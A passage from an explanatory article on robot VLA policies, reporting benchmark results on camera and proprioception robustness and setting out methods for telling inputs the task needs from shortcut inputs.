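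The benchmark also includes a retraining comparison, in which the wrist camera made a large difference only when the third-person camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the standard runs, and a version retrained with only the third-person camera succeeded in 95.3%. When the third-person camera moved, success was 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it.

Sensitivity to a factor can reflect the training data more than the model's design. After Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with altered viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. Newer models have since overcome much of the weakness with starting poses. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2% of runs with altered starting poses and in 87.8% of all the altered runs. Overall, π0.5 is 2.1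 points behind it, while the best of the original ten models reached 69.6%. The 2025 ranking therefore no longer describes the best policies, although changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult.

### Telling a needed sensor from a shortcut

A high score doesn't indicate which input would improve the robot's actions. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced either the images or the proprioception with zeros at each decision and compared the changes in the action. For a VLA called X-VLA, the images accounted for 29.6% of the combined change on LIBERO and about 93% in simulations of a Google robot. The score therefore depends on the setting as well as the policy.

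They then pushed the actions slightly further in the direction one input had already moved them. On LIBERO, doing this with the images raised X-VLA's success rate from 96.05% to 96.50%. Doing it with proprioception, which had the higher score, lowered the success rate to 77.35%. An engineer therefore can't improve a policy simply by strengthening whichever input scores highest. The loss doesn't show that proprioception is a shortcut, because exaggerating an input's effect is different from relying on it normally.

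Retraining can separate needed inputs from shortcuts, provided that the engineer compares the policies in two settings. One setting should resemble the training data. In the other, the suspected cue should no longer predict the right action, as when the table has a new height. For an input with a high score, the combinations suggest different explanations:

| Familiar conditions, without the input | Changed conditions, without the input | Likely explanation |
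|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The task needs the input |
| Same | Worse | The input is a backup |
| Same | Same | Another input carries the same information |
| Same | Better | The input is a shortcut |
| Worse | Better | The input helps, but the policy relies on it too much |

The height reading in the pen task belongs in the fourth row and OpenVLA-OFT's wrist camera in the second. Both would have looked dispensable if tested only under familiar conditions, and dropping them would have removed a useful camera along with a harmful reading. The explanations are only likely, because a different training method can move an input to another row, as it did for proprioception in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

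A retrained policy also can't stand in for the policy whose scores the engineer wanted to explain, because leaving out an input changes what the network learns from all the others. The pen policy without proprioception had to learn to tell from the images when to close the gripper. The original policy never needed to learn this because it had the height reading, so it might well fail if someone disconnected it. Likewise, the success of Yu and colleagues' retrained walking robot doesn't show that the original policy ignored the low-ranked channels.

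To explain the original policy, an engineer has to change its inputs without changing its weights. Zhao, Lu and colleagues did this by shifting the height reading, which showed why the policy missed the pen. They also retrained without the reading and found that a robot could pick up the pen without it.
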